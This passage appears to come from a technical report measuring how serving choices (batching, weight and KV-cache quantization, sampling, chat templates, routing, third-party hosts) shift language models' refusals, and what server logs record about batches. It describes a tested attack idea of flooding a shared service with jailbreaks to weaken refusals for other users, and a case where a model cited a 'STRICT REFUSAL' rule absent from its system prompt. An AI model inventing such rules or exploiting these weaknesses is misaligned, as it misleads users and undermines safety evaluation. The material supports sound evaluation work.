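Part of this correlation is automatic, since an answer cannot change its label without changing its text. The correlation is still useful because a deployer can measure text changes by comparing answers character by character, without a safety scorer, and these changes are common enough to show up in a small test. In the first seven models, batching changed the text of 4,051 out of 33,355 answers, but only 183 of those changes also changed the label.

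Batch size made little difference once it was above one. In the same seven models, about 12% of answers changed at every batch size from 2 to 32, and the safety flip rate was 0.58% at both 2 and 32. Sharing a batch at all apparently matters more than the size of the batch, so a safety test that sends prompts one at a time differs from production even if production batches are small.

The type of prompt mattered more, with misconception questions flipping in 2.7% of comparisons, jailbreaks in 0.8%, plainly harmful instructions in 0.3% and bias questions in 0.2%. The 50 misconception questions account for nearly half of all the safety flips in these seven models. The combined rate for jailbreaks and harmful instructions is about 0.6% before any correction for scoring errors. Models usually refuse a blunt request for help with a crime by a wide margin, and rounding errors are too small to overturn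 that. Changing the batch size didn't make any of the four types of jailbreak tested noticeably more successful.

### Gross change and net change

Banterhearts recorded the direction of 240 safety flips in Study B. Of these, 159 went toward refusal and 81 toward compliance. (The paper presents the counts alongside its 15-model results, but they include three larger models as well. "Refusal" and "compliance" here also cover safer and less safe answers to the bias and misconception questions.)

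There were about 42,000 comparisons across 18 models, 468 safety prompts and five batch sizes. In 240 of them the response flipped, a gross rate of 0.57%. Of these flips, 159 were toward refusal and 81 were away from it, so the net change was 78 toward refusal, or 0.19 percentage points.

Average refusal rates show only the net shift. An evaluator who compares nothing else would conclude that batching made the models very slightly safer, and would miss the 81 answers, also about 0.19% of the comparisons, that became less safe.

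Tests of average scores can completely miss changes in individual answers. Banterhearts checked whether batching moved average scores in the first seven models by more than 3 percentage points, and all 14 comparisons were well within that margin. But fewer than 1% of answers changed, counting changes in both directions, so the averages were very unlikely to move by more than 3 points.

### Study C: does it matter who shares the batch?

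Study C tested whether jailbreaks make a model less likely to refuse other prompts in the same batch. If they did, an attacker could flood a public service with jailbreaks and make it less safe for other users without seeing their messages.

In *Technical Report 143* (2026), Banterhearts ran each of 468 safety prompts alone and then with seven others, which were all harmless, all jailbreaks, a mixture of the two, or all prompts that tend to produce refusals. Refusal rates differed from the solo runs by at most 1.06 percentage points, and none of the tests for an overall effect was significant. Harmless and jailbreak neighbours had practically the same effect. This fits the arithmetic, which usually depends on the size of the batch and not on the content of the other requests. However, Banterhearts could confirm the intended batch for only 22.1% of the answers it checked, so the results don't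 prove that the attack fails.

Kadadekar reports that Study C could detect an overall effect of 4.7 percentage points or more. That threshold is for comparing the solo and batched answers as separate groups. Pairing the solo and batched answers to each prompt is more sensitive. By that method, all four batched conditions scored 0.43 to 0.78 points lower than the solo runs, with 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero. Study C therefore found a small effect of batching, but no effect of what the batch contained.

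Most of the flips went from refusal to compliance. The paper counts 28 of 31 in three of the four batched conditions. That count leaves out the fourth condition, in which the neighbours were prompts that tend to produce refusals. It had eight flips toward compliance and three toward refusal, so the total across all four conditions is 36 of 42.

Even the count of 31 flips overstates the evidence, because Banterhearts compared every condition with the same solo run. A prompt that the model refused alone and answered in every batch therefore counts three times. The paired results imply that the 31 flips come from only 15 to 19 different combinations of prompt and model, two of which moved toward refusal. Even with 15 combinations, a split of 13 to 2 would be unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.007). But Banterhearts added the test of direction after seeing the data and after retracting a first version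 of the report, which had presented the result as a "clean null".

It is also unclear what scored Study C. According to Kadadekar's appendix, a language model acted as judge, without knowing which other prompts were in the batch. According to the paper's limitations section, a pattern-matching program did the scoring. The technical report says that no judge was run because it would have taken 8 to 20 hours, but its description of the set-up names one. The program is more likely to have done the scoring. If it did, Study C's flips have not had the kind of check that removed 73% of the candidates in Study A.

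### Study D: batch-invariant kernels

Banterhearts' *Technical Report 138 Study D Addendum* (2026) reports a rerun of 55 flips from Study A, 44 on safety prompts and 11 on capability questions, on an H100 GPU. With standard vLLM, 22 of the 55 flipped again and 25 changed their text. With vLLM's batch-invariant mode on, all 55 kept the same label and exactly the same text.

Changing the kernels made every pair of answers identical, which is the best evidence that rounding causes the flips. This should not have happened if neighbouring prompts had influenced the model in some other way, or if the scorer had been inconsistent.

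Qi and colleagues saw answers vary on an H100 even without batching. Study D compared one solo run with one batched run, so some of the 22 flips could be ordinary variation between runs. A second solo run of each prompt would have settled this.

All 22 flips in Study D were on safety prompts. Ten were on bias questions, eight on misconception questions and only four on jailbreaks, so these were not 22 cases in which a model gave dangerous help. The 40% flip rate is not an estimate of how often ordinary prompts flip, because Banterhearts chose these 55 prompts for having flipped before.

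33 of the prompts that had flipped on a laptop GPU did not flip again on the H100, so a deployer can't rely on a list of fragile prompts from someone else's machine.

### Why do the studies disagree on direction?

Most flips in Study B made answers safer, while most in Study C made them less safe.

| Test | GPU | Toward less safe | Toward safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study A, after the apostrophe correction | RTX 4080 (laptop) | 26 | 18 |
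| Study C, three conditions | RTX 4080 (laptop) | 28 | 3 |
| Study B, all 18 models | RTX PRO 6000 | 81 | 159 |
| Study B, only the three models from A and C | RTX PRO 6000 | 7 | 36 |
| Study D, standard vLLM | H100 | 8 | 14 |

The choice of models does not explain the difference between Studies B and C. Study C's three small models were also in Study B, where they leaned even more strongly toward safer answers than the full set did. This contradicts the explanation Banterhearts suggests in its report on Study C, that small models may have weaker refusals and that Study B's larger models behaved differently.

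Batch size doesn't explain the difference either. Study C used batches of eight, and at that size the first seven models in Study B had 14 flips toward safer answers and four toward less safe ones. The models' initial refusal rates also don't explain it. A model that refuses most prompts can lose more refusals than it can gain, but both studies used the same models and types of prompt, so this should have shifted their results in the same direction. The studies also used different random seeds, which should not matter at a temperature of zero.

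That leaves the hardware, and perhaps the software version, as possible explanations. Banterhearts also suspects the GPU, although it lists Study A's GPU as an A100 and *Technical Report 138 v2* describes a laptop RTX 4080. Study D supports this explanation. Of the 22 prompts that flipped again on the H100, 13 had originally moved toward a less safe answer, but only eight did so the second time. Seven of the 22 reversed direction.

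The flips also involve very few prompts. For the three shared models, Study B counted 44 safety flips across five batch sizes, and these could come from as few as 12 combinations of prompt and model. The direction each study found may depend on how one type of GPU happened to resolve a dozen or two near-ties. If so, neither direction is a general property of batching, and a deployer would have to measure the direction on its own hardware. Running one set of prompts on both GPUs with the same software would test this, but none of the reports describes doing so.

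### Would larger models flip as often?

Commercial services mostly run models far larger than these. Banterhearts tested three somewhat larger models in Study B and found lower rates of 0.47% for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.30% for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.26% for Mistral-7B. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate fell steadily from 0.98% at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.30% at 14.8 billion.

That result is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. The session on the rented computer disconnected before Banterhearts could save the raw data, so only summaries survive and nobody can check the individual answers. Among the 15 smaller models, there was no sign that size helps, and the larger of them tended, if anything, to flip slightly more.

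No replication of the refusal results on larger models seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest later work measures changes in single tokens. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen2.5-0.5B processed fixed texts alone and in batches of 32. The top-scoring next token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19%), all among the 4.3% of positions where the two leading tokens were almost tied. Running the texts alone a second time, a control that Study D lacks, changed none of the top-scoring tokens. The paper cites rates of 0.3% to 1.3% from earlier work on larger models, so size alone doesn't seem to prevent such changes. However, these rates are per token, and most changed tokens don't affect whether the model refuses.

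Other features of the studies make it hard to predict production rates from them. Studies B, C and D used the number format FP16, whose steps are eight times finer than those of BF16, so flips may be more common in a service that runs in BF16. Study B limited answers to 256 tokens, while models that reason at length produce thousands. Its prompts were all single messages with no earlier conversation.

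The temperature of zero also matters. At higher temperatures, a model that is nearly undecided about a request refuses on some tries and complies on others even when the batch stays the same, so comparing one answer with another can't separate the effect of batching from that of random sampling.

### What 0.16% would mean in practice

The 0.16% applies to prompts like those in the test, most of which are unusual in everyday traffic. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day and 1% of them resemble the safety prompts. About 160 of those 100,000 requests would get a different kind of answer than if the model had processed them alone.

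The studies don't settle which direction the changes go, so it is unclear how many of the 160 would be less safe. The number would be about 54 a day with Study B's split and about 145 with Study C's. For a model as unstable as phi-2, the total would be closer to 650 than 160, assuming the same share of scoring errors as in Study A. A user who resends a refused prompt may also get another chance at an answer, because the new request will probably run in a different batch.

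For comparison, a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests would still answer 1,000 out of 100,000 of them, with or without batching. On these estimates, batching adds a fairly small number of failures to those the model already has and changes which prompts fail.

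## Which other serving settings change a model's behaviour?

Batching is probably one of the weaker influences on refusals. Kadadekar estimates that it affects about 0.16% of comparisons, and advises deployers to test quantization first because it has much larger effects on the same serving stack, as reported in a companion paper, *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026). Phi-2, the model most sensitive to batching, flipped on 2.39% of safety comparisons, whereas one quantized copy of phi-2 had a refusal rate on harmful requests 55 percentage points lower than the original's.

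### Quantizing the weights

Developers usually release weights at 16 bits each. A 4-bit copy rounds every weight to one of sixteen values and needs about a quarter of the memory. The software scales these values separately for each small group of weights, often 64. If the weights in a group range from −0.8 to 0.7, the sixteen values are 0.1 apart, so a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3. These errors are much larger than the rounding errors from batching and are the same for every request, so they can make a model consistently more or less likely to refuse.

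In 2024, Hong and colleagues tested compressed models on eight aspects of trustworthiness. They found moderate quantization largely benign, according to the summary in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026). Later studies of individual compressed copies found much larger effects.

Kadadekar compared 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. Eleven were 4-bit copies made with AWQ or GPTQ, two methods that use sample text to decide how to round the model's weights. In seven of the eleven, ordinary answers kept their quality while refusals fell by 12 to 68 points. The exact size of the change depends on the scoring method. When a language model judged the answers, the largest changes were 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ. None of the main versions in GGUF,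 a file format popular on personal computers, changed the judged refusal rate by more than 3 points at nominal widths of 4 to 8 bits.

Quantizing a model to 4 bits can make it either less or more likely to comply with harmful requests. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts, against 45.0% for the original. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, harmful continuations rose from 18.0% for the original Qwen2.5-3B to 24.2% for its 4-bit copy. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

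The two studies also found different results for Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies refused 23 and 21 percentage points less often than the original. Kaya's AWQ copy showed no significant change, and the GPTQ copy complied with jailbreaks 5 percentage points less often. The studies used different software, and Kadadekar tested plain harmful requests rather than jailbreaks.

Kaya's main experiment suggests that the software alone could change a model's refusals. Kaya took the exact rounding errors of a 4-bit copy and built other versions of the model with errors of the same size but in a different pattern. Across six versions with shuffled or random errors, refusals rose in some and fell in others, and the average change was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the estimated shift in refusals, and scaling the errors up increased it. The effect therefore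 depends on a copy's particular errors, so knowing only that a model is "4-bit" isn't enough to predict its refusals.

A general quality check can also miss the change. With half the real error, Llama-3.2-3B's rate of complying with jailbreaks had already fallen by 5.8 percentage points, although its predictions of ordinary text had barely changed.

The average effect is smaller than the worst cases suggest. Abbas and colleagues tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. At 4 bits, refusals fell by 4.7 points, as measured by a program that looks for refusal phrases. After correcting for scoring errors with human labels, they estimated that harmful compliance had risen by 2.6 points.

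At 8 bits, the changes are usually small. Kaya found no significant shift in any 8-bit copy, and Abbas and colleagues found one in only one model, which refused more often. A small average change can still hide a problem in one language. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that a GPTQ copy of Gemma-7B gave safe answers slightly more often than the original in English, but less often in Korean, where the share fell from 50.9% to 43.9%.

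Individual answers can also change when the overall rate does not. When Kaya supplied the start of a compliant answer, the 8-bit copies' answers were labelled differently from the original model's on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out. Supplying the start puts many answers close to the boundary between labels, so labels would probably change less often on ordinary prompts.

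Quantization can also make a model's answers depend more on batching. LLM.int8(), a widely available 8-bit method, rounds the model's intermediate results as well as its weights. Abbas and colleagues found that, with this method, rearranging a batch changed 57% to 119% as many multiple-choice answers as switching from 16 bits to 8 did. A 4-bit method that left the intermediate results at 16 bits showed no dependence on how the batch was arranged.

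### Quantizing the key-value cache

A deployer can leave the weights unchanged and compress only the KV cache. Because the model rereads the cache for every new token, an error in one stored number can affect the rest of the answer.

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) measured how many of a model's refusals turned into compliance when the KV cache was stored at lower precision. It tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals and Mistral-7B lost 15.2%. Gemma-2-9B lost almost none at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits.

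Some of these models were broken. Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was already 1,803 times its normal level at 6 bits, so many of its "compliant" answers may have been useless. Mistral-7B is more worrying because its perplexity rose by only 3%, so a deployer monitoring perplexity would not have noticed a problem.

Xu and colleagues trace the differences to a few unusually large numbers in the cache. When one scale covers both large and small numbers, the available values lie far apart, so rounding removes much of the detail in the small ones. In some models, refusals depend on that detail. Giving each channel of the cache its own scale restores most refusals in those models but has little effect in others.

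They also tried two 8-bit cache formats that vLLM offers. With E5M2, which uses more of its bits for range and fewer for precision, Qwen lost 30.3% of its refusals. With E4M3, it lost 7.1%, and with a simulated 8-bit format that has evenly spaced values, only 0.2%. A deployer who discloses only "an 8-bit cache" therefore omits an important detail, the format. The vLLM figures cover one model that is unusually sensitive to cache errors, so they show a possible risk rather than a typical rate.

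### Sampling settings

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much random sampling affects refusals by sending 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At a temperature of 1, between 12.6% and 23.6% of prompts got more than one label across the five tries, depending on the model.

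Even at temperature zero, 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts in Larsen's study received answers with different labels. This rate can't be compared directly with Kadadekar's 0.16% for batching, because Larsen counted a prompt if any of five answers differed, used three labels, and did not remove all the judge's inconsistencies. Requests for copyrighted text were much less stable than requests for help with hacking, so many of the changes concern a fairly mild kind of harm.

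The rate of full compliance was lowest, at 3.0%, at a temperature of 1. Larsen suspects that some answers were too incoherent to help anyone. A higher temperature mainly gives a persistent user more chances to get the model to comply. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) proposes turning off random sampling for prompts that the model would refuse at temperature zero. At high temperature, this preserved more refusals than ordinary sampling in 207 of 210 comparisons.

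Hosts sometimes get these settings wrong. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open Kimi models, investigated complaints about poor benchmark scores. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, it attributes a significant portion of these complaints to incorrect sampling settings. It now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in the reasoning mode of its own service. This top-p restricts the choice to the most likely tokens that together reach 95% probability. A safety test at temperature zero would not match the settings of that mode.

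Speculative decoding seems to matter little. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) found no change in safety rates across repeated runs of three pairs of models. Switching one group from FP16 to BF16 changed much of the text but not the safety rates.

### Chat templates and system prompts

A chat template turns a conversation into the single sequence of tokens that a language model takes as input, and inserts markers to show who is speaking. If the host's template differs from the one used in training, the model receives an unfamiliar prompt even though the user typed the same words.

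vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes such a case. An engineer ran Kimi K2 on vLLM and sent it 4,000 test requests, many of which called for a tool such as a web search. Moonshot's own service made 1,286 valid tool calls. The vLLM version made 218.

One cause was a security check in vLLM that dropped an option the chat template needed. Without it, the prompt lacked the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model often continued the text instead of answering. In other prompts, vLLM converted an empty message into a list, and the template printed the list's code into the conversation. vLLM also discarded some usable tool calls because their IDs had a slightly different format than it expected.

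After repairs to the template, the count rose to 1,007. Most of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the request hadn't offered, which Moonshot's service prevents with a separate program. The test covered only tool calls, but models learn to refuse in the same conversation format, so a broken template could plausibly affect refusals too.

The system prompt, which contains the deployer's instructions, comes at the start of that conversation. A deployer can use it to forbid a topic or loosen the model's usual caution, and users normally can't see it. *The name is not the model* compares two routes to a model of the same name. About one refusal in ten on one route, and none on the other, cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was absent from the logged system prompt. The model may have invented the rule, or a hidden layer of the service may have added it, and the caller can't tell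 which.

### Reasoning budgets and context limits

Many services cap how much a reasoning model can write before it answers. If the model reaches the cap before it finishes reasoning, it may give a hasty answer or none. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a 2-bit copy of Qwen3-32B reached the cap in 26.2% of its answers at temperature zero and 13.2% at 0.6. Accuracy was 60.6% at temperature zero and 65.0% at 0.6. The experiment changed the temperature and kept the cap fixed, so it shows that the two settings interact but doesn't measure the effect of a smaller cap, including any effect on refusals.

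Limits on reply length can also distort the scoring of a safety test. Kaya limited replies to 128 tokens. Some replies opened like a refusal, began to comply and then stopped at the limit. Human and automated labels disagreed on 27.9% of cut-off replies, compared with 12.9% of complete ones. If the limit were longer in production, users would see text that the tester never saw.

The context limit is the most text a service can process at once. A host with a low limit has to reject or shorten a long conversation, and shortening could remove safety instructions from the beginning. Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that context limits varied between hosts of the same open model, but they did not compare the quality of the answers.

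### Routing, and three faults at Anthropic

Requests under the same model name can go to different servers, or even different versions of the model. Abraham and Bucknall point out that Google offers a Gemini name that always refers to the latest stable model. A safety test run under that name in March may therefore apply to a different model from the one that answers in June.

Routing can also fail. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of processor, and three overlapping faults degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025.

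The first began on 5 August, when some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for conversations of up to a million tokens. It affected 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change in load balancing caused more requests to be misrouted. The rate peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Because the router tended to keep each user on the same server, some people got degraded answers repeatedly. The rate peaked at 0.18% for customers using Claude through Amazon's cloud and at less than 0.0004% for those using Google's.

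The second fault, which caused the stray Thai and Chinese characters, was a misconfiguration on Google's TPU processors. It affected three models, and only on Anthropic's own service.

The third bug was in the sampler. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. Some operations ran at 16 bits and others at 32, so they gave different results for which token was most probable. Engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 after fixing what they took to be the cause. The workaround had been hiding a second bug, in which a shortcut for finding the highest-scoring tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. In this case, batch size could cause a far more serious error than ordinary rounding, which changes the choice between nearly tied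 tokens.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, and had first tried changes on small groups of servers. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer may still score as correct. The scores were also noisy. A fault that hits 0.8% of requests would affect about eight prompts in a test of 1,000, and only if the test went through the faulty router. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms.

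Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. The postmortem covers answer quality but gives no figures for refusals, so the effect on safety is unknown.

### One model at many hosts

Anyone may run an open-weight model, and many companies do. Li and colleagues sampled 29 hosts in late 2025 and found that 23 offered DeepSeek-V3 or R1. Each host chooses its own number format, template and software.

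Moonshot tests how well other companies run its models. For *K2 Vendor Verifier*, it sent 4,000 requests to each host and compared the results with those from its own service. One measure is the share of tool calls that follow the required format. The other is how closely the host's decisions about when to use a tool match Moonshot's. A perfect match is unrealistic, since Moonshot's own service scores only about 84% when compared with itself, so Moonshot accepts anything above 80%. These are some of the results for one version of Kimi K2 in November 2025:

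| Host or engine | Tool calls made | Calls in the right format | Match with Moonshot's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | Reference |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100% | Acceptable |
| vLLM, run directly | 1,325 | 76.0% | Acceptable |
| SGLang, run directly | 1,269 | 73.1% | Acceptable |
| Together | 1,266 | 72.0% | Acceptable |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% | 50.6% |

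The hosts with format scores near 72% did about as well as the open-source engines on their own, so they may have lacked the extra program that forces tool calls into the right format. Nebius is harder to explain. The model used tools only half as often there as on Moonshot's service, which suggests a difference in the prompt, the settings or the model itself. A host's good result with one model also doesn't guarantee a good result with another. DeepInfra had a perfect format score here but scored 86.9% on Kimi K2 Thinking, tested the same day.

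Moonshot competes with these hosts for customers, which is a reason for some caution, but it has published the test program and half of the test set.

There is less evidence on safety. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* found that DeepSeek V3 behaved differently at different endpoints (the addresses users send requests to). Its abstract concludes that nobody can trace such differences to a particular cause unless providers tie the served system to a specific tested version.

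Some comparisons find no difference. On the engineering problems in *EngTrace* (2025), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored the same when hosted by CoreWeave as its average across hosts on matching problems. But it scored about 99%, so the problems may have been too easy to reveal a small fault.

### Which settings matter most?

The ranking below is based on the size of each effect and the strength of the evidence for it. It is rough because some studies measured changes in refusal rates and others counted changed answers or failed tool calls. System prompts, reasoning budgets and context limits are missing because none of these studies isolates their effect on refusals. They still belong in a disclosure because each controls what the model reads or how much it can write.

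| Setting | Measured effect | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Weights at 4 bits or fewer | Up to 68 points fewer refusals in one copy; 10 points less compliance with jailbreaks in another | Strong for small models: Kadadekar, Kaya, and Abbas and colleagues all found shifts |
| 2. Precision of the KV cache | 7% or 30% of one model's refusals lost, depending on the 8-bit format | Moderate: one study, but with models of up to 72 billion parameters |
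| 3. Chat template and tool handling | Valid tool calls rose from 218 to 1,007 after repairs | Strong for tool calls, where engineers found the causes; untested for refusals |
| 4. Temperature and other sampling settings | 13% to 24% of harmful prompts changed label within five tries at a temperature of 1 | Moderate: one study of four models, plus Moonshot's experience with hosts |
| 5. Routing between servers | 16% of one model's requests misrouted in the worst hour | Strong that it happened; no figures for refusals |
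| 6. Weights at 8 bits | Refusal rates mostly within 3 points of the original, with one shift of 10 points | Moderate: several studies of small models |
| 7. Batching | About 0.16% of safety comparisons | Moderate: four linked studies of small models |
| 8. Speculative decoding | No change in safety rates | Limited: one study at temperature zero |

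## What do servers record about batches, and why so little?

The 0.16% estimate for batching comes from small models on test machines. To check it on a real service, a deployer would need to know which batches its safety prompts ran in, and most serving software doesn't record that. By default, the operator gets a count of active requests and a few summaries, and more detailed logs are turned off.

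### Four levels of detail

Suppose a server runs ten engine steps in one second, five with 10 requests each and five with 50 each. The table shows what an operator could know about that second at four levels of detail, and which tools provide each level. Hugging Face's TGI (Text Generation Inference) is an engine like vLLM. NVIDIA makes TensorRT-LLM, an engine for language models; Triton, a server for AI models of all kinds; and Dynamo, which coordinates engines across many GPUs.

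| Level | What the operator would know | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Average load | About 30 requests were running | Gauges in vLLM and TGI, counters in Triton |
| 2. Distribution of batch sizes | Half the steps held 10 requests and half held 50 | vLLM's histogram, which counts tokens |
| 3. One record per engine step | Step 6 held 50 requests and took 100 milliseconds | vLLM's iteration log, Dynamo's forward-pass records |
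| 4. Batch membership | Step 6 held requests A, B, C and 47 others | SGLang's tracing, in part |

No step in this example held 30 requests, even though that was the average. A tester who runs safety prompts in batches of 30 might therefore use kernels that the production server never used in that second.

### What the standard metrics show

A vLLM server publishes its metrics at a web address, and a monitoring program such as Prometheus reads them at regular intervals. vLLM's *Production Metrics* lists a gauge for the number of requests in the batches now running. A gauge holds only its latest value, so the monitoring program misses any values between readings. TGI has a similar gauge for its current batch size. Triton counts the requests it has processed and the batches it has executed, so the operator can divide the first count by the second to get the average batch size.

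TensorRT-LLM offers less. NVIDIA's *TensorRT-LLM Observability* describes five basic metrics in version 1.1.0rc5. One counts completed requests and the other four measure delays, so none gives the batch size.

For the second level, vLLM has a histogram that sorts engine steps by the number of tokens they process, in ranges such as 9 to 16 or 17 to 32. That number can be very different from the number of requests. A step with 40 tokens might hold the next token for each of 40 users, or a single user's 40-token prompt. The two numbers match when every request is decoding one token at a time, but the histogram doesn't separate those steps from the others.

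vLLM has an optional setting to report how many tokens each step held with and without padding. To save time, vLLM can replay prerecorded sequences of GPU operations. These exist only for certain batch sizes, so it pads smaller batches to fit. The kernels process the padded batch, so its size is probably a better guide to rounding than the number of real requests.

The standard metrics also include a few fixed settings. An example in vLLM's design document *Metrics* lists the cache block size, whether prefix caching is on, and the number format of the KV cache. The format is given as "auto", so a reader would still have to work out which format the server chose.

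### Records of single engine steps

vLLM gained a log of individual steps in January 2026, after the contributor maxyanghu (2025), in *Add iteration level logging and enhance nvtx marker*, proposed it. Operators turn it on with the flag `--enable-logging-iteration-details`. According to vLLM's configuration reference, each entry gives the number of requests and tokens in prefill and in decode, and the time the step took.

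In the sample that maxyanghu posted, step 515 held 20 requests, all in decode, and took 10.99 milliseconds. A server at that speed runs about 90 steps per second, so a monitoring program that reads the gauge once a second would record about one batch in 90.

Dynamo can write similar records for vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM. NVIDIA's *Forward Pass Metrics Trace Reference* gives an example, whose main contents are these:

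| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Worker (the copy of the engine that ran the step) | 4192 |
| Sequence number of the step | 42 |
| Duration | 0.025 seconds |
| Requests in prefill | 2 |
| Prompt tokens computed in this step | 256 |
| Prompt tokens read from the cache | 64 |
| Requests in decode | 3 |
| Total length of the decoding conversations | 1,024 tokens |
| Requests waiting | 1, with 128 prompt tokens |

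The batch size is five. If each decoding request adds one token, the model processed 259 tokens in this step. The 64 cached tokens came from an earlier request with the same opening, or from an earlier chunk of the same prompt.

The record gives only totals, so it doesn't show how long each request is. The three decoding conversations average 341 tokens, but one might have 1,000 tokens and the others a dozen each. How the tokens are divided could affect rounding in the attention kernels. NVIDIA's *Observability*, a guide to running SGLang under Dynamo, lists two more fields, for the variance of the prompt lengths and of the conversation lengths, which narrow down the possibilities.

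The record contains no request IDs. If a safety prompt got an unexpected answer at about that time, the operator could not tell from this record whether the prompt was one of the five.

Records like this still hold much of what an auditor would need, because the number and lengths of the requests in a step affect rounding more than their text does. But the records don't link an answer to the steps that produced it.

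An operator could partly reconstruct that link from timing. vLLM's engine records when each request enters the queue, when the scheduler first picks it, when the scheduler removes it to free memory, and when new tokens appear. Because the scheduler puts decoding requests first, two requests decoding at the same time on the same copy of the model probably shared nearly every step. But vLLM mostly turns these times into summaries of delays, so the operator would have to save the raw times. The operator would also have to match them within each engine, because the clocks differ between processes.

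The step records can also have gaps. NVIDIA's *Forward Pass Metrics Tracing* calls them an "opt-in, best-effort analysis stream". Dynamo drops records when the write queue is full, to avoid delaying users' answers. Under SGLang, it also doesn't record a step if the GPU's timing data isn't ready. A missing sequence number shows that a record is absent, but the cause could be sampling, a full queue, a lost message or a crash. If Dynamo can't write to the chosen folder, it logs a warning and keeps serving users without recording that worker's steps.

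### How close are servers to recording membership?

SGLang's request tracing comes closest to recording which requests shared a batch. It follows individual requests through the parts of a server, and operators have to turn it on. A change to SGLang's code added an event at each scheduling step that attaches the same batch ID and size to every request in the batch. An operator could then group the events by ID and time to find out which requests ran together. They would need the time as well because the ID is the batch's address in memory, which the program can reuse.

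TensorRT-LLM may keep a similar record. NVIDIA's *API Reference* includes a limit on how many iterations of request statistics the engine keeps, and a separate NVIDIA settings list includes a switch called `enable_iter_req_stats`. If those statistics identify each request, they would show which requests were in each iteration's batch.

Banterhearts Research Lab's *Cross-Request Safety Leakage Under Continuous Batching*, the technical report behind Study C, concluded in March 2026 that no major serving framework provided batch-level telemetry for safety auditing. This claim was too broad, since vLLM's developers had merged the iteration log two months earlier. The claim was more accurate about records of which requests shared a batch. SGLang's events came from a tool for finding slow requests, and an auditor would have to reconstruct the batches from those events.

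### Why the developers stopped there

vLLM's metrics exist to help operators keep a service running. The design document names production monitoring and capacity planning as their purposes, and mentions automatic scaling as a common use. Someone deciding whether to add a GPU needs to know how long the queue is and how long users wait. A list of the requests in step 515 wouldn't help.

Bookkeeping can also slow the server. In vLLM, the part of the engine that schedules requests and runs the model is called the inner loop. Any bookkeeping there lengthens the pause between passes of the model, which delays every user in the batch. The developers therefore moved most bookkeeping to the web-facing process, which can do it while the GPU is busy. That process receives only what the inner loop sends it, such as new tokens, event times and the number of requests scheduled.

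vLLM's iteration log, for example, was on by default in its first version. One reviewer worried about the load on the server's main processor and about cluttered logs. Another argued that the feature was for GPU specialists, who are a small part of vLLM's user base, and that so much logging could confuse everyone else. A third pointed out that building the text of log messages in the core loop had caused problems before. maxyanghu rewrote that code and turned the log off by default.

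Other engines make the same trade-off. TensorRT-LLM turns iteration statistics off by default because collecting them at each step reduces throughput. SGLang's *Production Request Trace* warns that ordinary tracing can slow the server when batches are large, and offers a mode that moves the work to a separate process. vLLM also warns that detailed traces can add significant overhead. None of these warnings includes a figure for the slowdown, so it's hard to judge how much of the caution is necessary.

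Developers also have to maintain every metric they add. vLLM's developers write that metrics are often easy to add but can be difficult to remove, because users may miss the warning and be inconvenienced when a metric suddenly disappears. This happened with a metric that they had marked as outdated only in the code. They also say a metric is of little use unless it can be on by default in production. A detailed batch log would be hard to leave on by default.

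The usual formats, metrics and traces, may also be part of the problem. Metrics summarise a server over time and a trace follows one request, so neither naturally records which requests shared a batch. An operator can work this out from SGLang's traces only by comparing the traces of many requests.

These reasons mostly reflect who has asked for metrics so far, and none of them involves hiding information from auditors. If a regulator or a large customer wanted records of batch membership, the developers would have a reason to reconsider the overhead of keeping them.

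### The customer sees even less

All of these records go to whoever operates the server. A company that uses a model through an API normally receives the answer and its token count. If a third party hosts the model, the developer has no automatic access to the host's records either.

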